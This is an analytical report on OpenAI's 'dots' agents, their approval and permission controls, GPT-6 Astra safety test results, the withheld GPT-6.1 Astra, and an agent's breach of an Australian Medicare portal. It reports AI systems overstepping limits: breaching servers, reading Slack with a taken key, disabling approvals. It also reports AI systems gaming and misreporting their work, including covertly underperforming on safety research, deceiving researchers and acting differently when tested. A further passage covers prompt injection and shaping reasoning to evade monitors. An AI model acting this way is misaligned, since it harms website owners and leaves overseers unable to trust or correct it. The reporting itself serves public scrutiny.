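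Dots have been available to Australians on any of the listed plans since 2 December, and by then they could do more than at launch. With the owner's permission, a dot can log in to websites using passwords saved in 1Password or ChatGPT's own password manager. A new tab in the mobile app shows what a dot is working on, what it is monitoring and what it has finished, and lets the owner remove tasks. OpenAI also plans to give dots their own email addresses, so that a user can copy one into a discussion about meeting times to find a slot, and is working on dots that take notes and start follow-up work during a meeting.

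The new ChatGPT Wallet lets a dot pay for purchases its owner has approved. It works only for Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States, so it is not available in Australia.

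## How far a dot acts without a person

OpenAI's launch post used the heading "Dots can work on their own" and, further down, "You're always in control". Both can be true only if "on their own" has a fairly narrow meaning. "Limited human intervention", a stock description of AI agents, is also vague. It can mean that an agent starts work nobody asked for, continues while its owner is away, acts without asking permission, or passes work to other agents that its owner never sees. A dot does some of these things from the start and others only as far as its owner allows.

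### Four meanings of autonomy

| Kind of autonomy | Does a dot have it from the start? | What the owner can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting work unprompted | Yes, but only to look things up and make suggestions | Limit which apps it can read, or pause it |
| Continuing while the owner is away | Yes | Pause it |
| Acting without approval | In part, since some actions always need the owner | Set approval rules |
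| Delegating to other agents | Apparently, since Shipper's dot did so before launch | Follow the work and redirect it |

A dot can keep working while its owner is away, but the owner's absence doesn't by itself give it extra authority. If it needs an answer, it still has to wait for one. The owner can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's help page *Getting started with your dot*.

A dot's unprompted actions are usually modest. Keverenge describes a launch demonstration in which a dot, without being asked, detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two food deliveries with prices. The user picks one, and the dot brings up the order and waits for approval before placing it. The user makes both of the decisions that lead to spending money.

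In OpenAI's examples from December, the dot does more before its owner hears about it. In one, from the company's announcement of the wider release, a dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Reading the policy presumably means visiting the store's website. The read-only limit on unprompted research restricts where a dot can look much less than it restricts what a dot can change.

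Whether a dot acts without approval depends on the action. OpenAI reserves a few actions for the owner, has the dot ask before taking others, and lets owners set approval rules, called Custom Rules, for many of the rest. The default matters a great deal because many people never change it. OpenAI's workspace agents, a separate product that organisations set up in ChatGPT, need human approval by default for actions that can change something, according to the company's *Workspace agents security overview*. Whoever builds the agent can alter that default. In early tests of dots, one dot held an invoice until its owner approved it, and another had permission when it emailed a speaking agent. Both cases fit the same pattern, but they are too few to establish the default for dots.

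Delegation is the hardest to judge. A dot hands work to ChatGPT threads, and its owner can look at what is going on, but even Shipper, who was testing the product for a review, lost track of where the work was happening. It is also unclear whether the rules for a dot apply to the threads it starts. If a dot must ask before it emails a client, that rule protects the owner only if every one of those threads must ask too.

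### Three layers of control

OpenAI's launch post divides the controls into built-in safeguards, access and permissions, and action review and approvals. The three overlap, and they differ most clearly in who sets them.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), published on launch day, lists safeguards that the company builds in, including a model built to understand what the owner means, a protected workspace for each dot and secure sign-ins. The firmest safeguards are limits on particular actions. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), an article on a security-awareness site that draws on OpenAI's help pages, reports that the owner has to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. If those limits hold, they protect even a careless owner, because a dot that had gone badly wrong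 still could not lock its owner out of an account or transfer their savings.

The main weakness OpenAI admits to is prompt injection. A web page, email or document can contain hidden instructions, which the agent reading it may follow as though they came from its owner. OpenAI says its defences reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it". A chatbot tricked this way may give a bad answer, but the problem is worse for a dot, which may have access to its owner's email and be able to send messages.

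A dot's owner controls its access and permissions, sharing that control with the administrator in an organisation. The owner connects apps and chooses from three settings for website access. With "Always ask", the dot asks before opening each new site. OpenAI also offers "Always allow" but does not recommend it. For connected apps, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that permissions determine when ChatGPT can read from an account or act in it. They don't override a workspace's policies or widen what the account can reach, so an employee who cannot open the payroll folder can't give ChatGPT access to it by connecting an app.

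This is probably the most dependable layer, because a dot cannot leak or damage what it cannot reach, whatever instructions it has picked up. But permissions are broad and tend to last. When an owner approves a login saved in 1Password, the model never receives the password, which protects against theft. The dot then stays signed in until the website ends the session or the owner clears the browser's cookies. It doesn't need the password again during that time, so a dot approved for one errand on Monday may still have access to the account on Friday.

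Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying that owners cannot currently view, delete or edit individual dot memories. A dot and ChatGPT share memories, and turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing but doesn't erase what the dot already has. On personal plans, OpenAI may also train its models on the dot's actions and data from connected apps, unless the owner has turned that off.

Action review and approvals come last, just before an action. Owners can use Custom Rules to require approval for an action or block it. OpenAI says it designed dots to ask before making a payment or booking, and it also describes a separate check before a dot acts. A separate check is a good idea because a dot misled by a hidden instruction can't reliably assess its own next step. How much the check helps depends on whether the same text can also mislead the checker.

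An approval request lets the owner catch a wrong date or an unreasonable price, but it is much less useful for checking how the dot arrived at it. In the Activity View, the owner can select a task, see each action and redirect work in progress. Xcelcor advises opening it once a week, which is realistic for someone with a job but far too late to stop an email from being sent.

### A flight and an email

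Suppose a consultant asks her dot to book a flight for Thursday's meeting and tell the client when she will arrive. She has connected her calendar and email, so the dot can find the time of the meeting and the client's address. Because she has set website access to "Always ask", the dot must request her approval for each of the four new sites on which it compares prices. She then checks that the web address for her preferred airline is correct and approves the use of a saved login there.

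The built-in safeguards matter most while the dot is reading. One of the four sites might contain hidden instructions for visiting agents to send the traveller's details somewhere. OpenAI's defences may catch these instructions. If not, the separate check or a rule that the dot must ask before sending any email might stop the message.

Before booking, the dot asks again, and she sees that it has chosen the right day. If she requires approval for emails, she also reads the draft to the client and can correct the arrival time. If she has let the dot send routine messages on its own, she has no chance to catch the mistake before the client receives it, and she can't unsend the email, though she may be able to change the ticket later.

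By this point she has answered seven requests: four for websites and one each for the login, the booking and the email. She could have booked the flight herself in about the same time.

Suppose the airline cancels the flight at 2am. The dot is still running and signed in, so it finds another seat within minutes, but it has to ask its user before making a new booking. She is asleep, and the seat may be gone by morning. A dot with permission to rebook could get her to the meeting, but it might also book a flight to the wrong airport.

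### Too many requests or too few

The consultant could cut her seven requests to two, the login and the booking, by choosing "Always allow" for websites and letting the dot send email freely. But she would also lose two chances to catch the malicious website, including the most important one, the outgoing message.

Keeping every request also causes problems, because people who get many of them start to approve without reading, and then the requests take up time and protect nobody. Even in a good case like Newton's, 30 requests at half a minute each would use up the 15 minutes he spent on his dot. Shipper often had trouble with permissions in his test, though he did not say how much came from repeated requests and how much from faults. Either would give an owner a reason to loosen the settings.

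The advice to users so far is to sort actions by how much harm a mistake could do. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* distinguishes between letting an AI find a better internet deal and letting it sign the user up with a new provider. Xcelcor suggests starting with a site where an error would do little harm and leaving the bank for later. A reasonable rule along these lines would let a dot search and draft freely but require it to ask before it sends anything out of the owner's accounts or commits the owner to something. A $20-a-month subscriber would still have to write an access policy, which large companies leave to security staff.

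### What changed between launch and December

In the first two months, OpenAI gave dots more powers and required approval for the most sensitive ones, website sign-in and Wallet payments. When Xcelcor checked on 3 December, OpenAI had not published a list of the websites that support sign-in, so owners had no easy way to tell in advance which accounts a dot could enter.

At launch, dots were off for Enterprise customers until an administrator enabled them. OpenAI later turned them on by default. Its help page gives the date of this change as 18 November, although the company's general announcement came on 2 December. Employees still have to create their own dots, and each can have one.

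In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) describes the launch as generally well received. Altman told her that OpenAI limited the first release to Pro subscribers because dots need a lot of computing power and because a small release would help the company and its users learn how people use them. When OpenAI widened access, it credited improvements in efficiency. Lower costs are a good reason to sell a product more widely, but they are not evidence that the controls had worked well in the first two months.

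A good reception is weak evidence of that too. Users notice dropped messages and slow browsers, but a successful prompt injection could leave no visible sign. OpenAI took 54 days to find the June breach in its own records, and dots had been on sale for only 64 days when Ortiz wrote.

### Whom the approvals protect

On stage at DevDay, Altman compared a dot to "an AI helper that always has your back", CBS News reported. The description fits the approvals, which serve the subscriber's interests. Every request goes to the subscriber, who decides whether the action is acceptable to them, and the owner of the website involved has no say.

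This usually does no harm. An airline wants customers to log in and buy tickets, and the consultant may let her dot do so for her. But her approval does not authorize the dot to enter parts of the airline's system that are closed to customers.

Requiring approval for each new website would probably not have prevented the June breach. If the agent had asked someone at OpenAI whether it could open the Medicare statistics site, they would probably have said yes, because both the site and the figures it was meant to find were public. The trouble started after the agent opened the site. A read-only limit would have stopped it from writing files to the server, but not necessarily from reading files that were never meant for the public. Requiring approval for every action might have worked if the person approving understood the technical requests. Many subscribers wouldn't, and they would have a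 reason to agree anyway, since they want the answer.

Website owners therefore depend on the safeguards that OpenAI builds in and the subscriber cannot relax. In its apology, OpenAI stressed that the June model lacked the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, sets out protections for each stage of a model's life. The company aims to contain models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research, monitor them closely when its own staff use them, and guard released products against both misuse and misalignment. OpenAI could argue that a dot should therefore be safer for other people's websites than the June agent was, whatever its owner approves.

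This is the right kind of reply because it doesn't rely on subscribers to protect third parties. But it covers OpenAI's products in general, and OpenAI designs and runs the safeguards itself. A website owner can't set a Custom Rule, open the Activity View or pause someone else's dot. Apart from its own security, the site depends on OpenAI's monitoring and on how GPT-6 Astra behaves when a website denies it access.

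## The model inside dots and the model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had tested something close to this by the time it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, covers simulated office tasks that begin just after the model has hit a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. OpenAI wants the model to respect the barrier, but GPT-6 Astra tried to get around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

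Most of these tasks had low stakes, and OpenAI ran them without the other safeguards a released product has. They still come closest to measuring the fault behind the June breach. GPT-6 Astra did far better than the older model but failed almost one time in five.

### Three different models

| Model | Status | Part in these events |
|---|---|---|
| The June model | Internal and experimental; OpenAI did not intend to release it | Entered the Medicare statistics portal |
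| GPT-6 Astra | Released on 3 September 2026 | Powered dots at launch |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026; OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would withhold it | Did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two safety evaluations |

It is unclear which OpenAI model entered the Medicare portal in June. Fortune (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks later, in July, involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI had not publicly named and has since deactivated. The unnamed model could be the one that entered the portal, but that is a guess.

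OpenAI told Fortune that GPT-6 Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. That statement doesn't cover Australia, but OpenAI has said it never meant to release the June model, which suggests that this wasn't GPT-6 Astra either. GPT-6 Astra could still have the same faults, because models from one company tend to share training data and methods. Its behavior in tests is better evidence of whether it does than whether it was the model involved.

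### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the cancellation. In internal testing, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. People had expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help.

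*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports a narrower explanation from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety head. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the scope it had been given and the other on truthfully reporting what it had done during a task.

GPT-6 Astra also overstepped and misreported in some of OpenAI's tests, though less often than the model Jain compared it with. The headlines about lying and cheating make it sound as though only the other model did such things. A comparison like Jain's shows which model did better, but customers would also need to know by how much, and how well the better one did.

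Both faults are serious in an agent that works alone, because an owner who isn't watching depends on it to stay within its task and describe its work accurately afterwards. Kanchwala reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was due to power ChatGPT and Codex. Dots are part of ChatGPT, so OpenAI would probably have moved them to the new model before long. Withholding the model so close to the launch was a real sacrifice, because it would have made dots more capable.

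The reasons OpenAI gave for cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra concern what the model did in tests. The breach involved another model, so those reasons don't suggest that it led to the cancellation. A reader could easily infer that link from *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* (Young, 2026), which covers both the cancellation and the apology to Australia.

The dates are also evidence against a direct link. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at least 22 days after its security team had documented the Medicare incident. If the breach alone had been a reason to hold back a model, it would have applied to Astra too. By 28 September the breach was public and Kwon was due to face a parliamentary committee, so embarrassment may have made the decision easier. But if OpenAI had mainly wanted to look cautious in Australia, it probably would not have launched dots the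 next day.

OpenAI held back only one model in the generation. It released GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model, at DevDay, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, covers another related model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

### The evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned

To reassure people about dots, OpenAI said they ran on GPT-6 Astra, which it described as better aligned than the model it had just withheld. This is probably true, but it is a low bar, because OpenAI had judged the withheld model unfit for release. At the start of September, OpenAI had made a larger claim in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calling the model "our most aligned model".

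The support for that claim is in OpenAI's system card, which mainly compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives results from some of the most relevant tests, and lower is better in every row.

| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic reviewer blocks an action | Trying to get around the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Barrier in the working environment | Trying to get around the barrier | 64% | 19% |
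| Very hard hacking exercise with an off-limits server nearby | Attacking the off-limits server | 55.4% | 0% |
| Search tool is broken | Not telling the user | 77.8% | 1.6% |
| Office tasks, with rules on when to ask the user | Any of several unintended outcomes, such as an unauthorised purchase | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Replay of OpenAI employees' coding tasks | An action that a reasonable user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

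OpenAI designed the hacking exercise after the Hugging Face attack. It took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges, and planted an easier route to the answer on a server outside the assigned target. A model that keeps failing at the real problem has a strong incentive to cheat. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the server and solved the problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI's launch post gives 48% for the older model instead of 55.4%, but the difference between the two models is large either way.

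This exercise clearly resembles what happened in June, when an agent that could not find a figure by permitted means used another route. But OpenAI warns that two planted services in an unusually difficult hacking exercise provide limited evidence about other tasks. The barrier test is closer to everyday work, and GPT-6 Astra did much worse on it.

For the last row of the table, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex and had each model produce a new response. Another AI system simulated the results of the models' actions. A monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's responses (about one in 1,600) as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of the older model's. OpenAI cautions that its own coding work differs from what customers do, so the rate for dots could be higher or lower.

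In one example, an employee asked GPT-6 Astra to add fake users to a test workspace. When the normal system refused access, the model opened an administrative connection and wrote the new memberships directly into the database. In another, a user asked it only to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Searching for credentials was one of the few faults the monitor flagged more often in GPT-6 Astra than in the older model.

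In a third case, the user wanted an automated helper to check code every hour. GPT-6 Astra set one up with far broader permissions than the job needed and switched off approval for individual actions. This mistake would matter more in a dot, which keeps running, than in a single coding session.

### Tests of dots themselves

A model can behave differently when it has tools, standing instructions and more time, so OpenAI added an appendix on dots to the system card on launch day. For the appendix, OpenAI repeated some of the earlier tests with simulated deadlines from four minutes to a year, to see whether GPT-6 Astra was more likely to break rules when it had longer to work.

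The barrier test did not bear out OpenAI's main worry about persistence. The model tried to get around the restriction in 17.2% of runs with a four-minute limit, and still did so in 15.0% with a limit of one year. The small drop may mean only that the model put less effort into the tasks, since it used less simulated time when it had a year.

OpenAI sent dots 50,000 simulated emails in 100 batches. Of these, 16,600 were attacks that tried to make a dot reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments, and none succeeded. But some attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra outside dots in an independent benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. When attackers had 15 attempts at each scenario, they succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

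The weakest result came from long sequences of work. OpenAI gave a dot an initial task, several related tasks and then a final one, all in the same environment. The dot's permissions often changed along the way without anyone telling it, and it had to infer the new limits from business records and common sense. It exceeded its permissions in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten.

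These were moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, and OpenAI found no severe ones. More tasks give a dot more chances to commit a violation, but if every task carried the same independent risk, going from seven tasks in total to twelve would raise the rate from 8.6% to only about 14%. The rest of the increase could be chance, or it could mean that a dot becomes worse at keeping track of its limits as its history grows. OpenAI wants people to keep a dot for months, long enough for it to do far more than twelve tasks.

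In a separate test, OpenAI changed the permissions or the job while the dot was working. The dot responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the change in permission was explicit. It therefore helps if owners tell a dot clearly when a permission has ended.

### Does the model behave differently when tested?

AI models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Researchers read it to find out why a model did something. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks, the possibility of being in a test came up in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its scores will make its conduct with customers look better than it is.

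To check for this, OpenAI removed every case in which either model had mentioned a test, and GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than the older model. The check is reasonable, but it works only if the model writes its suspicion down. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, objected that GPT-6 Astra relies less on written reasoning than earlier models, so its awareness of tests is harder to measure.

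OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what appears in its reasoning. Researchers asked models to follow arbitrary instructions in their reasoning, such as alternating upper and lower case letters. In reasoning of similar length, GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to leave out what a monitor is looking for. Transformer reported that Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend.

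OpenAI let two outside organisations test the model before release. One of them, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had three days. In one of its simulations, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. At the highest reasoning setting, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in about half of all samples.

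The most troubling result came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where the internet seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model went outside the exercise and attacked what appeared to be other people's software. In some cases, it invented identities and made useful contributions to a project so that the developers would trust it and accept malicious code.

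When the institute stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs. GPT-6 Astra therefore follows an explicit limit far more reliably than one it has to infer, as the tests of dots also suggest. This does little to help website owners, because few people will tell a dot which parts of someone else's server are off limits.

The model often tried to ask the user for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Everything was simulated, so nobody was harmed. The model often suspected this, and the institute did not know how much that suspicion influenced the model's actions. The institute noted that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before doing damage there.

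### What researchers found after the launch

On 4 November, five weeks after dots went on sale, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they asked it to help with some kinds of safety research. To measure this, researchers gave it matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when they described the work as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as research on making AI more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

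The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the drop in quality. The drop was linked to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI accepted that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. It also found that the gap grew during training, but it did not find exactly why.

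Few people will ask a dot to do safety research, and the result gives no reason to expect a dot to deliberately do a poor job of ordinary errands like booking a flight, which don't raise comparable doubts. The result is more relevant to jobs with an ethical side, such as drafting a dismissal letter or pressing a tenant for late rent. We don't know whether GPT-6 Astra would deliberately do these jobs poorly without saying so. An owner would have trouble noticing, because a deliberately weak letter looks like an honest attempt.

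The finding also weakens the case OpenAI made in September. Before the release, the UK institute looked for sabotage of safety research and found none, but OpenAI's staff later encountered covert underperformance in their own work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for two faults, one of which was misreporting its work. GPT-6 Astra has the same fault, though it may well have it to a lesser degree, as Jain said.

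On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the institute had hardened against attack, with no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it in every completed run without human help, and both did original security research in the process. GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised the network.

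The conditions favoured the models because the institute had turned off their safeguards, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A customer's dot runs with its safeguards on, and they blocked 87.5% of high-risk hacking activity in OpenAI's tests. The experiment measured how well the models carried out an attack they were assigned, so it provides no evidence that a dot would start one during a task such as comparing internet prices.

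A lapse by GPT-6 Astra could do more harm than one by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber ability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The institute considered its own result consistent with that rating. The agent in June got into a server that accepted commands without a password, which took persistence more than skill. GPT-6 Astra is much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to push past a refusal, but if it does and its safeguards fail, far fewer websites are secure enough to stop it.

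### Which model dots use now

OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra since launching dots. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, about two weeks before the company opened dots to Plus subscribers. It is unclear whether OpenAI has moved dots to the newer model.

If OpenAI has replaced the model inside dots, the UK institute's December result still applies, since both models broke into the network. But the September tests and the figures on covert underperformance would describe the old model. A dot keeps its name, memories and access when OpenAI replaces its model, so an owner who came to trust one in October may have been judging a different model from the one that now reads their email.

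## Jason Kwon's apology to the parliamentary committee and what followed

Kwon gave evidence on Tuesday 6 October at the New South Wales Parliament in Sydney. Before going in, he told reporters "I am sorry for what happened" and took no questions, Pearlman reported. He opened his testimony by apologising for both the access and OpenAI's response. "That should not have happened," he said of the access, according to an account published by The Straits Times.

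The committee's inquiry covers AI in general, so the hearing also dealt with subjects other than the breach, especially copyright. Earlier in the hearing, the head of the Australian Recording Industry Association had warned that artists would become "roadkill" if AI companies got their way.

### Kwon's testimony

Briskey, the chair, called the Medicare breach "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon did not dispute this, and said OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and that the company should have told the affected bodies much sooner.

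He explained the delay the same way the written apology had, saying that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He added that the situation was new to the company and that it had since learned it is better to warn people "even with partial information". He also said OpenAI should use all the right channels, so that several parts of a government hear about an incident.

Members also asked why OpenAI had emailed a public inbox. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon attributed this to staff who saw the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their "technical counterparties". He said that in retrospect OpenAI should have gone directly to government officials. He added that communication inside OpenAI "could have been much better".

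This is believable, because people who find a flaw in a website normally report it to the technical staff who can fix it. But it does not explain why OpenAI waited a month before writing to that inbox.

In his most important answer, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. Services Australia had missed the intrusion for almost three months, and there is no sign that it was about to find it. OpenAI deserves some credit for volunteering something it could probably have kept to itself. But Kwon's answer also means that Australia depended on the company responsible to search its own records and admit what had happened.

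Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated". That is accurate, since the server accepted commands without a password, but it isn't reassuring, because many more AI agents could manage a break-in that takes little skill. He sensibly suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. OpenAI's agent had got in by accident, but he said other people might use agents to attack websites on purpose.

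He also described what OpenAI had changed:

- It would notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated.
- It was reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025.
- It had added monitoring that lets staff stop a model's training if the model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, as Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) describes.

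Kwon said OpenAI had so far found no incidents involving Australian websites beyond those already public, and that it would "adjust our approach" if it found more.

These measures mostly concern models in training and testing, so a member might reasonably have asked what protected websites from a released product such as dots. The reports of the hearing by Information Age, Pearlman, The Straits Times, White and Xinhua describe no exchange about dots or DevDay. Each report covers only a few questions, so someone may have raised them, but at least one of the five would probably have mentioned a confrontation with Kwon over a launch only a week old.

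Towards the end, Andrew Hastie, an opposition MP, gave Kwon 60 seconds to persuade Australian parents and workers of the benefits of AI. Kwon talked about scientific breakthroughs and climate change. Even before the breach became public, more Australians saw AI as a risk (44%) than as an opportunity (17%), according to an August survey by JWS Research reported by Pearlman.

### The figures OpenAI offered

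To show how seriously it takes the problem, OpenAI announced the size and cost of its review the week before the hearing, and Kwon added the share of computing power in his testimony.

| Figure | What it measures | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 organisations notified worldwide | Notices about cybersecurity incidents involving misaligned agents | Each recipient can confirm its own notice, but OpenAI has not published a full list |
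| About 50 petabytes of data under review | The volume of records OpenAI is searching | Very little without access to OpenAI's systems |
| More than US$500,000 a day | The cost of the search | Whether it fits the number of chips OpenAI says it uses |
| A "low double-digit percentage" of computing power | The share OpenAI uses to improve alignment | Very little, because the total and the earlier share are not public |

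The number of notified organisations is a poor measure of the damage the agents did. In Australia alone, the notices covered cases ranging from commands run on the Medicare server to automated requests sent through a public crime map. The total also depends on what OpenAI considers worth reporting, so a lower threshold would raise it even if the agents behaved no worse. OpenAI did not notify the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare at first, but later did.

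OpenAI has to search 50 petabytes of material, most of which may be harmless. Its own models are helping with the search, so the result depends on how well they recognise misconduct by other models. An outside reviewer would want to know how many known incidents the search finds in a test, which can't be inferred from the volume of material or the cost.

Information Age reports that the review uses around 7,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models. The review's stated cost of half a million dollars a day works out at about $3 per chip per hour, which is a plausible rental price. The two figures are therefore consistent, but both come from OpenAI and measure effort rather than results.

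The alignment figure matters most for the future and is the hardest to interpret. Kwon said the share had "substantially increased", but a rise from 9% to 11% would mean something very different from a rise from 1% to 15%. "Alignment" is also a broad term, since it can include training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, which also makes the product more useful. Someone with OpenAI's computing records and a fixed definition of alignment could check Kwon's claim, but the public has neither.

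### Anthropic's evidence and Altman's absence

Anthropic, the OpenAI rival that makes Claude, appeared before the committee on the same day. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had looked for unauthorised activity by its models on Australian government systems and found none. He said Anthropic would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner" if it had found any, which seemed to Pearlman to be a dig at OpenAI.

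Orr's evidence was favourable to Anthropic but narrow. Anthropic had recently discovered that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations elsewhere during testing. Like Kwon's, Orr's assurance about Australia relied on his company's search of its own records, and his promise of a quick warning concerned a situation Anthropic had not faced.

Jeffrey Bleich, Anthropic's special envoy and a former US ambassador to Australia, said recent incidents had shown that some risks from AI "are no longer theoretical". Members also questioned Anthropic about its use of copyrighted work. Bleich replied that it would be "technically impossible" to reach agreements covering all the content used to train a model, White reports.

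Sam Altman did not come to Sydney. Australian politicians had already tried to question him once. *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (AsiaOne, 27 September 2026) reports that the head of a Senate inquiry called the chief executives of both companies to appear. Both companies declined to send executives to a Senate hearing on 1 October, citing short notice, and the hearing never took place. Four days was short notice for a trip from California, and the date fell just after DevDay, but short notice was a weaker excuse for Altman's absence on 6 October.

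Pearlman thought sending someone as senior as Kwon showed OpenAI was serious about repairing relations, but said Altman would have attracted far more coverage and helped the company make its case to the public. His headline more bluntly described OpenAI as avoiding the "full public glare".

A better reason to want Altman before the committee was that he had met Marles in September and, by Marles's account, had not mentioned the breach. Kwon could answer for the company's policies and apologise on its behalf, but Altman was the best person to say what he knew at that meeting. Either OpenAI had failed to tell its own chief executive about a break-in at a foreign government's website, or he knew and chose not to raise it.

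### Did OpenAI break the law?

When Albanese disclosed the breach in September, he said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026), an Associated Press story reprinted by Broadband Breakfast. Several Australian AI experts wanted the company prosecuted, as the headline of Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) indicates. When Kwon testified, the government was still considering whether the breach had violated Australian law.

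Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), citing the Guardian, reported on 10 November that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach. The government has not clearly explained why in public. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked him that day whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

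Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be "an argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". That argument could make a prosecution difficult, because hacking offences generally depend on what a person intended and knew. By OpenAI's account, nobody there authorised the agent to enter the server. The agent itself cannot be a defendant. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove that the company had criminal intent or knowledge, even though it did not notice the intrusion for 54 days.

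Government officials have suggested a way around this. On 10 November, Albanese released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident, one of which asks the Attorney-General's Department to consider changes to the criminal law. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Another is to make the worst breaches of AI regulation a crime.

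The "failure to prevent" offence would shift much of the argument from what OpenAI's staff knew to what they should have done. In a case like the June breach, a prosecutor could point out that the model had live internet access and fewer safeguards than a public product, and that monitoring missed the intrusion. OpenAI could answer that the harm was slight and quote Albanese, who called the direct implications "minor" while insisting that the incident was serious. Albanese also avoided saying whether the breach would have violated the proposed laws. This was partly understandable, because a court would need definitions of "harmful conduct" and "reasonable steps", and the recommendation is only for officials to explore the idea.

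The recommended offence targets the company, but the AI researcher Toby Walsh wants to go further and make the people who run AI companies criminally liable. He argued that the companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough".

Many AI companies call for more regulation, but Carly Kind, the Australian Privacy Commissioner, worried that they "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already", White reports. She said existing cybersecurity frameworks were directly relevant to frontier AI companies' work, and that their application had potentially been "largely ignored".

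### The committee's advice

On 12 October, six days after hearing from Kwon, the committee wrote to Albanese with early advice. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

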